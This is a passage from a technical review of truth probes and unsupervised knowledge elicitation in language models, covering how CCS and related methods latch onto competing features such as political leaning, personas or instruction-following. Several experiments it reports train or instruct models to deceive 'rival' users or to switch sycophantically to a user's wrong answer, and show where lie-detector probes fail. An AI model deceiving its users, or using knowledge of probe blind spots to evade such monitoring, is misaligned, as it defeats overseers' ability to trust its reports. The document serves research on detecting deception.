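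The usual signs of success would then be misleading. A CCS probe could have a low loss and the labels could be easy to predict from one another, since a competing feature can satisfy both conditions. Agreement between several methods could also mislead the developers, because on LIAR nearly all the methods produced labels that agreed with political leaning. Rereading the prompt wouldn't help, because it would already state the right concept.

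Checking a few known cases would catch some failures but not others. Suppose the developers label 20 items and accept the method if it gets at least 15 right. A method that follows a feature unrelated to the truth has a 2% chance of passing. If the feature agrees with the truth on 90% of the items that people can judge, the chance of passing is 99%, even if the feature matches the truth only half the time on the rest. LIAR is an easy case for this check because political leaning was unrelated to correctness throughout the dataset.

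The swapped prompts suggest a check that needs no labels. Developers can ask for correctness in one run and for a suspected competing feature, such as political leaning, in another. If both runs divide the statements in nearly the same way, at least one has probably returned the wrong concept. The check only works for competing features that developers have thought of.

In the comments on the earlier post by Shrivastava and colleagues, a reader worried that developers would settle for the smallest fix that improves the latest benchmark. The team replied that a method which solved 90% of the problem across realistic stress tests, including new ones built by other people, would be worth using where 90% is enough. Canavan and colleagues apply the same caution to their own datasets, since a method could pass all of them and still fail on a real task for a reason none of them covers.

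## Attempts to remove or outvote the false feature without labels

Several groups have tried to weaken the competing feature without knowing in advance what it is.

### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues designed cluster normalisation for features that both texts of a pair share, such as an added "Banana" or "Shed". Ordinary normalisation leaves traces of these features because it subtracts the same average gap from every pair. Cluster normalisation looks for the groups first and then subtracts each group's own average:

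1. Average the two activations in each pair.
2. Sort these averages into clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups and doesn't need to know in advance how many there are.
3. Within each cluster, normalise the Yes activations and the No activations separately.
4. Train CCS or the principal-component method on the result.

In the earlier example, the Yes activation exceeded the No activation by 5 with one word and by 3 with the other. Here is what remains of those gaps after each method is applied.

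| Word in both texts | Yes minus No | After subtracting the overall average | After subtracting the cluster's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 5 | +1 | 0 |
| Second word | 3 | −1 | 0 |

The first step is meant to protect the truth feature by averaging the activations of the two texts in each pair. Truth raises one text's activation and lowers the other's, so it cancels in the average, while the shared word affects both alike and remains. Clustering should therefore group the pairs by the word and not by truth.

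The same reasoning applies to Alice's stated opinion. Within the cluster where she says "positive", a text agrees with her if it ends in "positive" and disagrees if it ends in "negative". Agreement with Alice therefore varies exactly with the last word, and normalisation removes both.

The table gives accuracy on film reviews for Mistral-7B, in per cent.

| Added feature | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Supervised ceiling |
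|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word | First principal component | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Random word | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Alice's opinion | First principal component | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |

With random words, both methods recovered most of the lost accuracy. With Alice's opinion, CCS improved by 21 points but the principal-component method hardly changed. Laurito and colleagues wanted probes that would also work on texts outside the training clusters, so they normalised the test reviews in the ordinary way. The gains therefore don't depend on cleaning the test data.

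Cluster normalisation had broadly similar results on five other open models, helping less with Alice's opinion than with random words. Phi-2 was an exception, as the method made its probes worse when Alice gave her opinion. The researchers suggest that Phi-2 may be less capable than the others.

### What clustering can miss

Cluster normalisation can remove a competing feature only if that feature divides the pair averages into groups. Two fixed words do this well, but length varies continuously and may form no groups. Political statements might separate by topic before political side. Each topic cluster would then contain statements from both sides, and normalising within it would leave political leaning in place.

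This may explain why the method failed a later test. Canavan and colleagues applied it to GSM8K problems with a professor's answer in the prompt, and accuracy did not improve appreciably for either CCS or the principal-component method. Alice's opinion is always one of two words, but the professor gives a different number for almost every problem. Two problems on which the professor favours Response 1 may have nothing else in common. The method could group them only if the model represented which response matches the number strongly enough for this to stand out from the content of the problems. Canavan and colleagues don't offer an explanation, and they also used a different model, so the type of feature may not be the only reason.

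They did not run cluster normalisation on all their datasets. Its effect on naturally occurring features such as political leaning therefore remains uncertain.

Another weakness is that the clusters can match the correct answers. Both texts in a film-review pair contain the same review, so their average can contain the review's sentiment. If all the positive reviews fell into one cluster, every text in it ending in "positive" would be true and every text ending in "negative" would be false. Subtracting the averages would then remove the difference between true and false texts along with the difference in the last word. The accuracies above show that this did not happen on a large scale, but it could explain some of the remaining gap to the ceiling.

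Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the pair averages contain no information about the answer, and say that this needs more study. An experiment by Schouten and Bloem gives some reason to doubt the assumption. They found a direction in Llama-2-7b's activations that separates statements about cities by whether the claim is true when any "not" is removed. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" fall on the same side of it, so averaging the two would preserve this information. The experiment doesn't show that the feature is strong enough to determine the clusters.

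Small clusters carry a similar risk, and the method allows clusters as small as five pairs. With balanced labels, all five pairs would have the same correct answer about one time in sixteen, and normalisation would then remove truth from that cluster.

Even with perfect clusters, cluster normalisation leaves one kind of false feature in place. Suppose the model represents whether a text either is true or ends in "Banana", but not both. This feature matches truth in the "Shed" cluster and is the opposite of truth in the "Banana" cluster. It takes opposite values on the two texts in every pair and averages to zero in each balanced cluster, so normalisation doesn't remove it. A probe that followed it would be right about half the time.

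Cluster normalisation also fails to separate what a model knows from what a simulated person knows. On the true and false statements in CommonClaim, it changed accuracy by at most one percentage point with any of the three prompts, so the differences between prompts remained. Laurito and colleagues conclude that the prompt had changed the knowledge feature itself, so there was no distracting feature to remove.

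### Requiring the same answer for every paraphrase

A true statement stays true when someone rewords it. In 2023 a team at the research group EleutherAI and elsewhere worked on a successor to CCS that includes this rule. The method is called VINC-S, short for variance, invariance, negative covariance and supervision. It gives each direction w a score with four adjustable weights:

score(w) = α · variance + γ · negation consistency − β · variation among paraphrases + σ · separation of labelled examples

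The first two terms use the average activation over all paraphrases of a statement. When α and γ are equal and the other weights are zero, the method reduces to finding the first principal component of the differences. Setting only σ to zero gives a version that finds the direction without labels. The best direction is an eigenvector, so the method needs no random starting point.

The new term can help against features that depend on wording. If three paraphrases of a claim score −1, 0 and 1 along a direction that tracks length, the method penalises that direction for their variance of 0.67. But the term doesn't help against a character's opinion that stays the same across paraphrases. A character who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia will reject both "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Australia's capital is Canberra". The character's opinion scores −1 on both, so it gets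 the same zero penalty as truth.

Paraphrasing also preserves any competing feature that depends on what a statement means. A reworded statement about an unpleasant event still describes an unpleasant event, and a reworded misconception is still a misconception. Paraphrasing could remove the part of a political leaning that lies in loaded vocabulary, but not the part that lies in the position itself. A random word would also survive if it appeared at the end of every paraphrase.

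EleutherAI tested VINC-S on a benchmark of twelve tasks, using models fine-tuned to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentions Bob. The researchers trained probes on easy questions with Alice in the prompt, then tested whether the probes could pick out the truth on harder questions with Bob in the prompt.

In this setup, "what the speaker would say" is a serious competitor to "what is true". The two give the same answers throughout the training data and paraphrasing eliminates neither, so only the test with Bob distinguishes them.

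Averaged over all layers, with a uniform format around the paraphrases, the results were:

| Method | AUROC with Bob, harder questions |
|---|---|
| Best settings of VINC-S | 0.648 |
| Labels only | 0.630 |
| Variance and negation consistency only | 0.611 |

The best settings all used the variance term and left out negation consistency, which hurt performance when results were averaged over layers. EleutherAI wrote that paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful", but every effect was small. At a layer chosen for being informative, most settings that included the variance term performed about equally well.

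EleutherAI describes the project's experiments as largely unsuccessful. It also notes that Burns and colleagues found paraphrase invariance unhelpful in later work on training strong models with weaker models' labels. EleutherAI still thinks the idea is worth trying again with more capable models, whose judgments should depend less on wording. That would make the model's representation of truth more stable across paraphrases, but it would probably also stabilize its representation of other people's beliefs.

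### Voting among many probes

Instead of removing the strongest feature, one can look at many directions and hope that truth wins a vote. Canavan and colleagues reasoned that even if the most salient concept is wrong, one of several salient concepts may be right. They built ensembles from either random probes or the first principal components, using 128 or 256 at a time. The label-free version, called consensus weighting, works as follows:

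1. Use one probe to label the training set.
2. Compare its labels with those of the ensemble so far.
3. Give the probe a weight of 1 if it agrees on more than half the examples, and −1 otherwise.
4. Add its weighted scores to the ensemble and move on to the next probe.

The vote decides only the sign of each probe's weight. Negative weights stop probes that point in opposite directions from cancelling out, but the procedure never discards a probe or makes one count for less.

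A vote of this kind helps when most probes detect truth weakly and make unrelated errors, because those errors tend to cancel, but it makes the result less accurate when most probes share an error. In the earlier two-feature example, the differences were (2t, 4b), where t follows the truth and b follows an unrelated feature with twice the contrast. A random direction in this plane sorts the questions by b about 70% of the time and by t about 30% of the time.

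Suppose 128 such probes vote. About 90 of them follow b, and after the procedure flips them to agree with one another, their scores add up to roughly 290 times b. The other 38 or so follow t, and their scores add up to only about 73 times t even if they all agree. The ensemble therefore labels every question by b, although a single random probe would have a 30% chance of following truth.

Voting among principal components has a different problem. The components' scores are uncorrelated on the training data by construction, so if the scores are roughly normally distributed, any two components will agree on about half the examples, whatever they represent. Agreement with the majority is then very weak evidence of which sign a component should have.

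On LIAR, only ensembles of principal-component probes avoided following political leaning when the prompt asked for correctness. Canavan and colleagues report this result for the ensembles in general, but they weighted them in two ways, one using consensus, which needs no labels, and the other using easy labelled questions. Their description therefore does not establish that the label-free version succeeded.

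Adding many weak components can also dilute a dominant feature, such as political leaning, without making the result track the truth. Suppose the first component tracks political leaning with scores of 4 and −4, and 127 further components add unrelated scores with a variance of 1 each. The sum of these smaller components has a standard deviation of about 11. The sign of the total then matches political leaning only about 64% of the time, down from 100% for the first component alone.

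On Civil Comments, however, Canavan and colleagues found that the principal-component ensemble did not avoid the competing feature. They conclude that ensembles help occasionally but not reliably.

They also rescaled every probe's scores to the same variance so that the probes whose scores varied most wouldn't dominate. On GSM8K with the professor's opinion, this made performance worse, probably because, at least for principal components, rescaling gives the lowest-variance components as much influence as the highest-variance ones. If truth lay on a single component out of 256 and the rest were noise of equal variance, the ensemble would be right only about 52% or 53% of the time.

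Canavan and colleagues also suggest correcting unbalanced training sets by labeling the data roughly with zero-shot prompting, then resampling it so that both labels are equally common. They did not test this, and they warn that other features could interfere. On data like LIAR, the rough labels might follow political leaning, and resampling would then balance the two political sides but not true and false statements.

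### Listing the candidates

Schouten and Bloem say they want to find all the directions, whereas cluster normalisation aims to eliminate the less relevant ones. Solving their eigenproblem gives a complete set of directions in order of contrast, and one can list the principal components of the differences in the same way. The table shows which of the first five components best predicted the correct answer in Llama-2-7b, and its accuracy.

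| Dataset | At the answer | At the full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | First (100%) | Fourth (94%) |
| Cities | First (99%) | Second (97%) |
| Amazon reviews | First (94%) | Second (92%) |
| SNLI | First and third (77% each) | First (81%) |
| COPA | Second (71%) | Fifth (65%) |
| RTE | Second (68%) | Second (66%) |

A useful direction was often near the top of the list even when the first component was close to chance, so a list can include a truth direction that a search for a single direction would miss. But no fixed rank works, since the second component was right for cities at the full stop and useless for comparisons at either position. Telling these cases apart required correct labels.

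Each direction also has two possible signs, so five directions give ten possible labellings. On SNLI, two components predicted the answer equally well, which suggests the best direction may lie between them. If two directions have the same eigenvalue, every mixture of them does too, so the method has narrowed the search to a plane rather than two candidates.

People can sometimes work out what a direction represents by reading the texts at its extremes, as with sentiment in COPA. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates a related task. It searches for superficial features that a text classifier relies on, tests whether they affect its predictions, and then retrains part of the classifier to depend on them less. For a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, it confirmed nine of ten proposed features, including a known reliance on words the two sentences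 share. The retraining raised accuracy by up to 12.6 percentage points on a test set built to expose such shortcuts.

Ravuru and Srivastava find these features without extra human annotation, but their classifiers have already learned from correct task labels, which define what counts as a shortcut. In unsupervised elicitation, a similar system could help by describing each candidate feature in words, but it would have no basis for deciding that political leaning is the shortcut and factual correctness is the goal.

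A description of a candidate feature may not show whether it represents the truth either. In a post about their experiments, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues argue that even a short list of candidates could be hard to check, because several may look plausible. A capable system might represent the views of other capable systems, including one almost identical to itself that is wrong about the point in question. It could use this representation to reason about what would follow if one of its own beliefs were mistaken. The represented beliefs would be as coherent as the system's own and would match them almost everywhere.

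Truth might also be missing from the list, since some features may appear only with particular prompts. Farquhar and colleagues say they would become more optimistic if someone proposed an objective way to tell whether the model's own knowledge is among the features found. They would also change their minds if researchers showed that models store their own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge, or designed an unsupervised loss with a strong argument that it singles out the model's own knowledge. None of cluster normalisation, paraphrase invariance or voting does any of these.

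Once developers have a list of candidates, they need no labels to find the questions on which two of them disagree. Only these questions can separate the two, because, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* points out, two readings that never disagree in the data lead to the same probe. If the candidates differ on 5% of 1,000 questions, developers have 50 to examine. To decide which candidate is right on those 50, they need someone who knows at least some of the answers.

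## What labels on easier questions can and cannot fix

People who can't answer the hard questions can usually answer some easier ones. Canavan and colleagues describe how an unsupervised search on the hard questions might produce several candidate features, and how a few trusted labels on easy questions might then show which one is the truth. For this to work, each false candidate must give the wrong answer to at least one labelled question.

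### Four labels that leave the choice open

Suppose a model represents both the correct answer to a question and the answer most people would give. Developers label the first four questions below and want the model's answer to the fifth.

| Question | Correct answer | What most people believe | Labelled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is steam hotter than ice? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is 7 larger than 12? | No | No | Yes |
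| Do cows eat grass? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is Paris in Brazil? | No | No | Yes |
| Does each part of the tongue detect only one taste? | No | Yes | No |

Both features fit all four labels, so the labels give no reason to prefer either. Training a new probe doesn't help. As in the earlier two-feature example, let truth contribute t to the activations and popular belief contribute 2b, where t and b are +1 for Yes and −1 for No. A probe with weights w₁ and w₂ gives the score

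s = w₁t + 2w₂b

On the labelled questions b always equals t, so the score is (w₁ + 2w₂)t. The weights (5, 0), which follow the truth, therefore give the same scores and the same loss as the weights (0, 2.5), which follow popular belief. The losses would still be equal after adding ten thousand more questions on which most people are right.

Instead, the training procedure determines the weights. Gradient descent starting from zero, or a penalty on squared weights, gives popular belief twice the weight of truth because its contrast is twice as large. On the tongue question, this probe scores −1 + 4 = 3 and wrongly answers Yes. A search without labels also favors the feature with the larger contrast.

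A fifth label, on a question that most people get wrong, can change the outcome. If training runs long enough without a penalty, the probe eventually relies on truth alone. But the first step of gradient descent weights truth and the false feature in the proportion 5 to 6, which still gets the new question wrong. The labels on which the two features agree outweigh the one on which they disagree. A heavy penalty on large weights has the same effect as stopping after the first step. With these contrasts, the features would have to disagree on more than three-eighths of the labelled questions for the first step to favour truth.

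### The "quirky" models of 2023

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark on which EleutherAI tested VINC-S in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. The benchmark consists of models that answer correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob. They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of twelve datasets, which gave 96 models.

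Bob's errors follow simple rules. In addition problems, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he would accept 31 + 24 = 65. He thinks a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, and he calls a product review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words.

Mallen and colleagues ranked each dataset by difficulty, for example by the size of the smaller number in a sum. In their main test, they trained probes on Alice's easiest quarter and applied them to Bob's hardest quarter. They measured success as

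share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor of 0.53 comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling of 0.87 from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts.

| Method | Training questions | Share recovered on Bob's hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | Alice's easy ones, with labels | 75% |
| CCS | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
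| First principal component | Alice's easy ones | 54% |
| CCS | All | 15% |
| First principal component | All | 36% |

The best method reached an AUROC of 0.79 on hard questions that the model answered wrongly. It recovered 89% of the gap when the training questions were not limited to easy ones.

The last two rows show that CCS did much worse when questions nobody can label were added to its training set, even though its main attraction is that it can train on such questions. The full set also varies in speaker and difficulty, so it may contain competing features that Alice's easy questions lack. Variation in wording hurt the unsupervised methods too. On Mistral 7B, mixing at least ten styles of prompt cut the share that CCS recovered from 67% to about zero, while the share for logistic regression on contrast pairs only fell from 87% to 83%.

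Mallen and colleagues point out that Alice's labels have the same gap as the four questions above, because the model's output in her prompts is also the correct answer. In practice, whether a probe followed the output or the correct answer depended on its layer. Probes on middle layers mostly kept reporting the correct answer when Bob appeared, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answer. CCS and the principal-component method rarely switched, even though they were less accurate overall.

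The researchers therefore took each probe from the earliest layer that performed nearly as well as the best layer on Alice's questions. Applying this rule requires no labels for Bob's prompts, but they adopted it partly because middle layers had generalised better in their own tests, which did use such labels.

These results were encouraging in 2023, but the setting was favourable. Light fine-tuning had added Bob's errors to models that already represented the right answers, whereas a real misconception may appear throughout the pretraining text. Mallen and colleagues also describe a case that their design leaves out, in which a model always relies on something that differs from the truth only on questions people can't check.

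### Where later probes stopped transferring

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested transfer on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They used statements that are true by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction, or as a matter of ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

The same probes almost completely failed on sycophantic answers, with an AUROC of about 0.55. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, first without any context and then with a biography of a user who claims expertise and states an answer. They kept the cases where the model switched to the user's answer. In these cases the truth differs from what the user wants to hear, a distinction that ordinary statements don't test.

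A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on every kind, including sycophantic answers. So a general direction existed, but labels from one kind of statement had not been enough to find it. Ying and colleagues found that the similarity between a probe's direction and that of a probe trained on the target data predicted almost perfectly how well the first probe would transfer. This explains the failures, but a developer couldn't use it to predict them without labels from the target data, which the second probe needs for training.

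Unsupervised elicitation usually starts from a base model, where the problem was milder. In the base version of the 70B model, probes trained on ordinary statements reached 0.74 on sycophantic answers, compared with 0.62 in the chat version.

Difficulty can also prevent transfer when no competing feature has been added. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes transferred well among simple factual tasks but poorly to harder ones, including some that involve counting cities in a list. Changing the prompt template made little difference.

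### Number comparisons as a guide to the truth

Canavan and colleagues tried three ways of using labels on easy data to counter the competing features in their datasets. The easy data were statements that one number is larger than another.

The simplest method trains a supervised probe on these number comparisons and applies it unchanged to the hard questions. Early trials with more kinds of easy statement gave similar results on the mathematics problems. The second method trains one probe on a weighted sum of the supervised loss on the number comparisons and the CCS loss on the unlabelled hard questions.

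The third uses the same ensembles of random probes or principal components as the majority vote, but weights each probe in proportion to

e^(A / 0.1)

where A is its AUROC on the number comparisons. A probe that sorts the comparisons perfectly gets about 148 times the weight of one at chance. If one probe out of 128 is perfect and the rest are at chance, it holds 54% of the total weight, so the labels can make a single probe dominate. The weights are always positive, though. A component that separates truth from falsehood perfectly but points the wrong way gets almost no weight unless someone reverses it first.

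| Test | Result with easy labels |
|---|---|
| Mathematics with a professor's answer | Accuracy still fell |
| Political statements, asking for correctness | The number-comparison probe and the mixed loss followed political leaning, but ensembles of principal components did not |
| News comments, asking for explicitness | No method clearly preferred explicitness to toxicity |
| Shell commands, Llama 3.1 70B | The number-comparison probe reached 0.87 AUROC |
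| Shell commands, Llama 3.1 8B | The number-comparison probe reached 0.67 AUROC |
| Mathematics mixed with political opinion | No method was clearly more confident about mathematics |

The clearest success was on the shell commands with the larger model, where the number-comparison probe never used the unbalanced training set. It scored 0.87, higher than the 0.79 that a method could get just by recognising commands from the weaker model. With the smaller model, the probe had no advantage because CCS reached 0.75 on a balanced training set.

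The failure on political statements is more surprising, because a probe trained only on number comparisons can't have been fitted to the strongest feature of political statements. But number comparisons don't vary in political leaning, so their labels don't prevent the probe's direction from overlapping with it, and a small overlap may be enough to cause the failure. Suppose truth has a contrast of 0.2 on political statements and political leaning has a contrast of 2. If the probe lies almost exactly along the truth direction but has a cosine of 0.15 with political leaning, truth contributes about 0.2 to its output and political leaning contributes 0.3, so the answer follows political leaning.

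The mixed loss has a similar weakness. A probe can combine one direction that sorts number comparisons correctly with another that sorts political statements by side. This probe fits the labels because political leaning doesn't vary among the number comparisons, and it has a low CCS loss because political leaning is consistent. Easy labels would rule this out only if the model represented truth strongly and along the same direction in both subjects. If that direction is weak on political facts, adding political leaning to the probe still lowers the CCS loss. Canavan and colleagues don't test this explanation, and the small model may instead not have learned the political facts.

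### A secret bit told to allies and rivals

In September 2026, Dylan Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* examined the gap in Alice's labels in a setting simple enough to analyse exactly. In its game, the prompt gives a model the value of an access flag, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and their meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting a particular letter.

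With allies, the true value and the prescribed answer are always the same. A probe trained on ally trials to find the truth therefore gets exactly the same labels as one trained to find the prescribed answer, and comes out as the same probe. With rivals the two labels are exact opposites, so

AUROC as a truth probe + AUROC as a prescribed-answer probe = 1

A truth score of 0.006 on rival trials is thus also a score of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

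Jayabahu trained some probes only on ally trials and others on both ally and rival trials, all with correct labels, then compared their scores on new rival trials. Some models had learned the game through rewards, while others were only instructed to deceive rivals.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on allies | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewards (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
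| Llama-3.1-8B, rewards | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructions | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewards, same answer to every rival | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewards, same answer to every rival | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last column shows that the truth could still be read from the model, so the 0.006 does not mean that the model had stopped representing the truth or had learned to hide it. In the last two rows, the ally probe mostly followed the truth, although its training labels had the same ambiguity. The labels therefore do not determine whether the probe follows the truth, and the result can differ from one model to the next.

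Another experiment, by Jayabahu, gives the clearest real example of the four-question problem. It gave Llama-3.1-8B different wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals. For one wording, a probe trained on that wording's ally trials and a probe carried over from a reference wording both got every new ally trial right. On the same rival trials, the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986. A developer who could check only the ally trials could not have known which probe to choose.

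Jayabahu sets out the remedy's limits. Training on both kinds of trial uses about twice as many examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from separating the labels. The remedy also requires labelled examples of deception, which developers may not have for a model they haven't caught deceiving anyone. And since the prompt states the bit, the probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt instead of anything the model concluded.

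To test for copying, Jayabahu made the model work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. In an instructed Gemma model, a probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This suggests the probe was reading the result of the comparison. But no model deceived rivals reliably in the queue version. A probe carried over from the stated-bit game to a reward-trained Gemma model fell to 0.282 on the queue version, so even labels that separate truth from the prescribed answer in one task may not do so in a closely related one.

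### Probes that follow a persona or obey instructions

The game has only one rival to the truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (September 2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues looked for several rivals at once. They had three models answer 1,486 questions, once as an ordinary assistant and once as a persona who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a character from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The resulting dataset of 8,916 responses includes only questions that the ordinary assistant gets right, so the models demonstrably have the answers.

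Every false response follows a persona's prompt and every true one follows the assistant's, so a probe could tell them apart from the prompt alone. The researchers therefore also placed both responses after the persona's prompt. In this version, the true response is out of character, disobeys the prompt and is less probable.

They built three further tests, each of which sets truth against one suspected rival:

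- For likelihood, a long run of earlier rounds rewards false answers until the model expects another one.
- For persona belief, the prompt says that Nora privately thinks 7 × 6 is 13 but may or may not say so.
- For compliance, the prompt demands an answer in square brackets, and the correct answer appears in round ones while a wrong answer appears in square ones.

The probes from earlier work differ mainly in their training data. The table shows AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B. A score near 0 means the probe has truth and falsehood reversed.

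| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest and deceptive role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
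| Truthful and dishonest replies to one prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Facts plus forced-opposite questions (new) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All the earlier probes shown here score reasonably well on the original prompts but below chance on compliance. In their training data, the truthful answer was usually also the obedient one. A large training set didn't prevent this. The probe trained on the most data, almost 130,000 responses, scored 0.032 on compliance.

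The new probe's training set adds one kind of example to the true and false facts. For example, a prompt says to answer "No" to any question, then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The model puts more than 99% of the probability on "No", which follows the instruction but is wrong. The training set includes both "Yes" and "No", labeled for correctness, so a probe that tracks obedience or likelihood can no longer fit all the labels.

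Most of the improvement comes from these examples. Adding them while keeping to the same two topics as the plain-facts probe raised the score under a shared persona prompt from 0.885 to 0.975 and the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000. The perfect compliance score was expected, because the researchers designed the training data to remove that competing feature. The persona result is better evidence because the training data contained no personas.

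The new probe scored at least 0.900 on both persona tests in all three models, which no earlier probe did. But on Gemma 3 27B with the shared persona prompt, the probe trained on truthful and dishonest replies scored higher, at 0.934 compared with 0.900. The new probe's weakest results were for fictional characters, with a low of 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books on the same model. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that a model's training data contains so much about such worlds that their facts have become entangled with real ones. If so, a coherent and well-documented falsehood is harder to separate from the truth, which is consistent with the argument about consistent doctrines.

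The study tests only models of up to 70 billion parameters, in single exchanges where a prompt sets the persona. It counts an answer as true only if it matches both the facts and the ordinary assistant's belief. Informed people believe those answers too, so a probe that detected accepted opinion rather than truth would pass every test in the table.

### Testing where the candidates disagree

A probe can pass tests on ally trials, Alice's prompts or number comparisons and later fail, because truth and its rival agree on these cases or the rival doesn't vary. The informative cases are those where truth and its rival differ, such as rival trials or a true answer that breaks an instruction. Jayabahu recommends including such cases in any evaluation, and von Klinski and colleagues show that adding them to the training data can also help.

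Drawing more labelled questions at random is a slow way to find them. Jayabahu gives a simple rule for a related design. If two candidate labels agree on a share γ of the cases and a test needs at least n disagreements, it needs about

n / (1 − γ)

cases in total. To get 25 disagreements takes 500 cases when the candidates agree 95% of the time and 2,500 when they agree 99% of the time. If they always agree, no number is enough. Developers do better to construct the disagreements, as the forced-opposite questions do, but then they have to know which rival they are trying to exclude.

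Of the features that can displace the truth, accepted expert opinion is the hardest to rule out with labels. Developers would need questions that experts get wrong but whose right answers someone knows. Medieval medicine and Ptolemaic astronomy come close, since both were once standard, but the corrections appear many times in modern models' training data. Developers could look for questions that researchers settled only after a model's training data ended, and whose answers surprised experts. Such questions are probably rare, and they may differ from the ones that remain open.

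Researchers may not have identified every feature that competes with the truth. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" scored at least 0.99 on the tests for likelihood, persona belief and compliance, but only 0.171 when both responses came after the persona's prompt. It must have been following something that none of the three tests had isolated, and von Klinski and colleagues don't know what it was.
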